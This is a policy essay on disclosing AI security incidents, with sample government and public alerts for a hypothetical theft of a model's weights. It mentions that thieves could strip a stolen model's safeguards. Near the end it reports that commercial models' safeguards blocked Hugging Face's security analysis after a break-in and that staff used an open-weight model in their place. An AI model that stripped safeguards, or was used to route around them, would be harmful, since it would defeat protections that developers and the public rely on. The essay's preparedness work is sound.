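This is a good example of a confidential warning among allies. The developers told their own government, which told an ally, and the public got a version it could use. The British confirmation was valuable because the public could not check the companies' claim without seeing the method. The American government briefed Britain even though it had a selfish reason to tell nobody, since its spies might have exploited the weaknesses.

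The public message worked without describing the method because the remedy is the same whatever the weakness is. A public notice about stolen weights could also leave out the method, since offline backups help against many kinds of attack. However, people guess at what a vague notice leaves out. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reported a sharp fall in the price of Bitcoin, and the *Financial Times* soon reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a widely used standard.

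A theft would be harder to disclose because doing so could mean admitting a failure and alerting the thief. The two companies faced neither problem, and the remedy had been ready since 2024, when the United States published the new standards. American and British signals intelligence agencies have also shared secrets since the 1940s, so the briefing did not need a new channel or much new trust.

These accounts also do not mention a private warning to China or Russia, whose banks and companies depend on internet cryptography too. If the United States gave them none, they learned about the problem when everybody else did and could reasonably suspect it of keeping a useful weapon. The episode therefore does not show whether a government would tell a rival about a shared danger, or whether the rival would believe it.

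### A first alert in three versions

The drafts below are for the hypothetical theft, and M stands for the stolen model. The developer sends the first to its own government half an hour after becoming sure of the theft.

> This notice, sent on Monday at 9.30 a.m., is for the duty officer and investigators only. Early this morning someone used an administrator's account to copy the weights of our model M. We are sure that nobody authorised this. We do not know who did it, whether the copy is complete, or whether anyone is running it. M is better than any public model at finding software flaws, and a thief could remove its safeguards. The data went to two servers abroad. We attach their addresses, the exact time of the copying, the files' sizes and digital fingerprints, and the account holder's name. We have disabled the account, cut the outgoing connections and copied our logs. Could you please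 ask both countries to have the servers' disks, working memory and connection records preserved today? We will send the next update by Tuesday noon. You can check that this notice is genuine by calling the number you already hold for us.

This version includes nearly everything the investigators need at first. It omits the logs, which are long and would help another thief if they leaked. It also omits any guess about the culprit, which officials might repeat as fact.

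The home government then writes to each of the two countries with a suspect server.

> This message, sent Monday at 1 p.m., is for your cyber agency and police. Do not share the attached address with anyone else. We have good reason to believe that someone stole the weights of an AI model, M, from a company here early this morning. M is unusually good at finding software flaws. We know of no attack that has used it. A copy may be on the server at the attached address, which is in your country, or may only have passed through it. Please have the server's disks, working memory and connection records preserved today, before anyone switches it off or contacts the customer who rents it. We attach fingerprints of the files. Please tell us by 6 p.m. whether you can help. You may warn people who need to protect themselves, but without mentioning the server. We will send our next update by Tuesday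 at 6 p.m.

The home government has removed the administrator's name, the method of entry and the address in the other country because the recipient can act without them. It has kept the description of the model's abilities because an official needs a reason to ask a judge for an urgent warrant. A third country that has no suspect server but has hospitals the model could harm would get the same message, with a list of precautions instead of the server's address and the request.

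The public notice can wait until Friday if nobody has been attacked, which gives the police four days with the servers. Any attack would be a reason to publish it at once.

> This notice, issued on Friday at 4 p.m., is for everyone. Someone has stolen a copy of M, an AI model that can find weaknesses in software. We know of no attack that has used it. Install updates from your usual suppliers as soon as they appear. Require a second proof of identity at login, close remote connections you do not need, and keep a backup offline. Nobody should ask you for a password or a payment because of this theft. Hospitals, banks and public services can get more advice from their national cybersecurity agency. We will publish an update here by noon on Monday.

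The notice leaves out the servers, the countries, the method and when the developer noticed. It includes the sentence about passwords because scammers would probably start sending fake warnings within hours. Naming the model will embarrass the developer, but leaving out the name would make every AI company's customers wonder whether they were affected, and journalists would probably learn it anyway.

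### Who is left out

The ten founders of the AI institutes' network represent 35 of the UN's 193 member states, counting all 27 in the EU. A few of the others, such as China and India, have AI safety bodies, but most have nobody whose job is to understand a frontier model. At a 2026 roundtable, transcribed in the United Nations' *Navigating the Challenges of AI in Cyberspace*, Rice remarked that most states may feel left out of debates about AI and cybersecurity because the great powers frame those debates around their own rivalry.

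Even countries in the better-prepared group may lack a dependable channel. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Others may have private arrangements that the assessment missed, but a foreign official with an urgent warning might not know about them.

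A state without an institute can receive warnings by naming its cyber response team as its contact point for AI and listing the team in the UN directory. The main expense is staff. Keeping one person at a desk around the clock takes just over four full-time employees (168 hours a week ÷ 40 hours each), before allowing for holidays and illness. Small neighbouring countries could share a desk if each also named someone at home who could act on a call.

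Companies can also be left out. A warning sent through the Frontier Model Forum reaches its members, but these do not include newly founded developers, firms that host other companies' models or volunteers who maintain widely used software. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to pass information on to vulnerable companies. To do this after a theft of weights, governments would need a list of those companies prepared in advance, since officials will not have time to compile one then.

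Many of those at risk could do little with an alert. The head of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, told the roundtable that hospitals, schools and town governments often fall below what he called the "security poverty line". He also warned that hurried repairs can disrupt sensitive equipment such as pipeline controls. For such organisations, the most useful warning may be one sent to their suppliers, who can repair the software and test the update before anyone installs it.

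He added that a warned company may lack an AI model it can use to analyse an attack. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, the safeguards on the leading commercial models blocked this work, so its staff used an open-weight model that he understood to be Chinese. A government's list of companies to warn should therefore record which ones have already arranged access to a model their security staff can use to analyse an attack.
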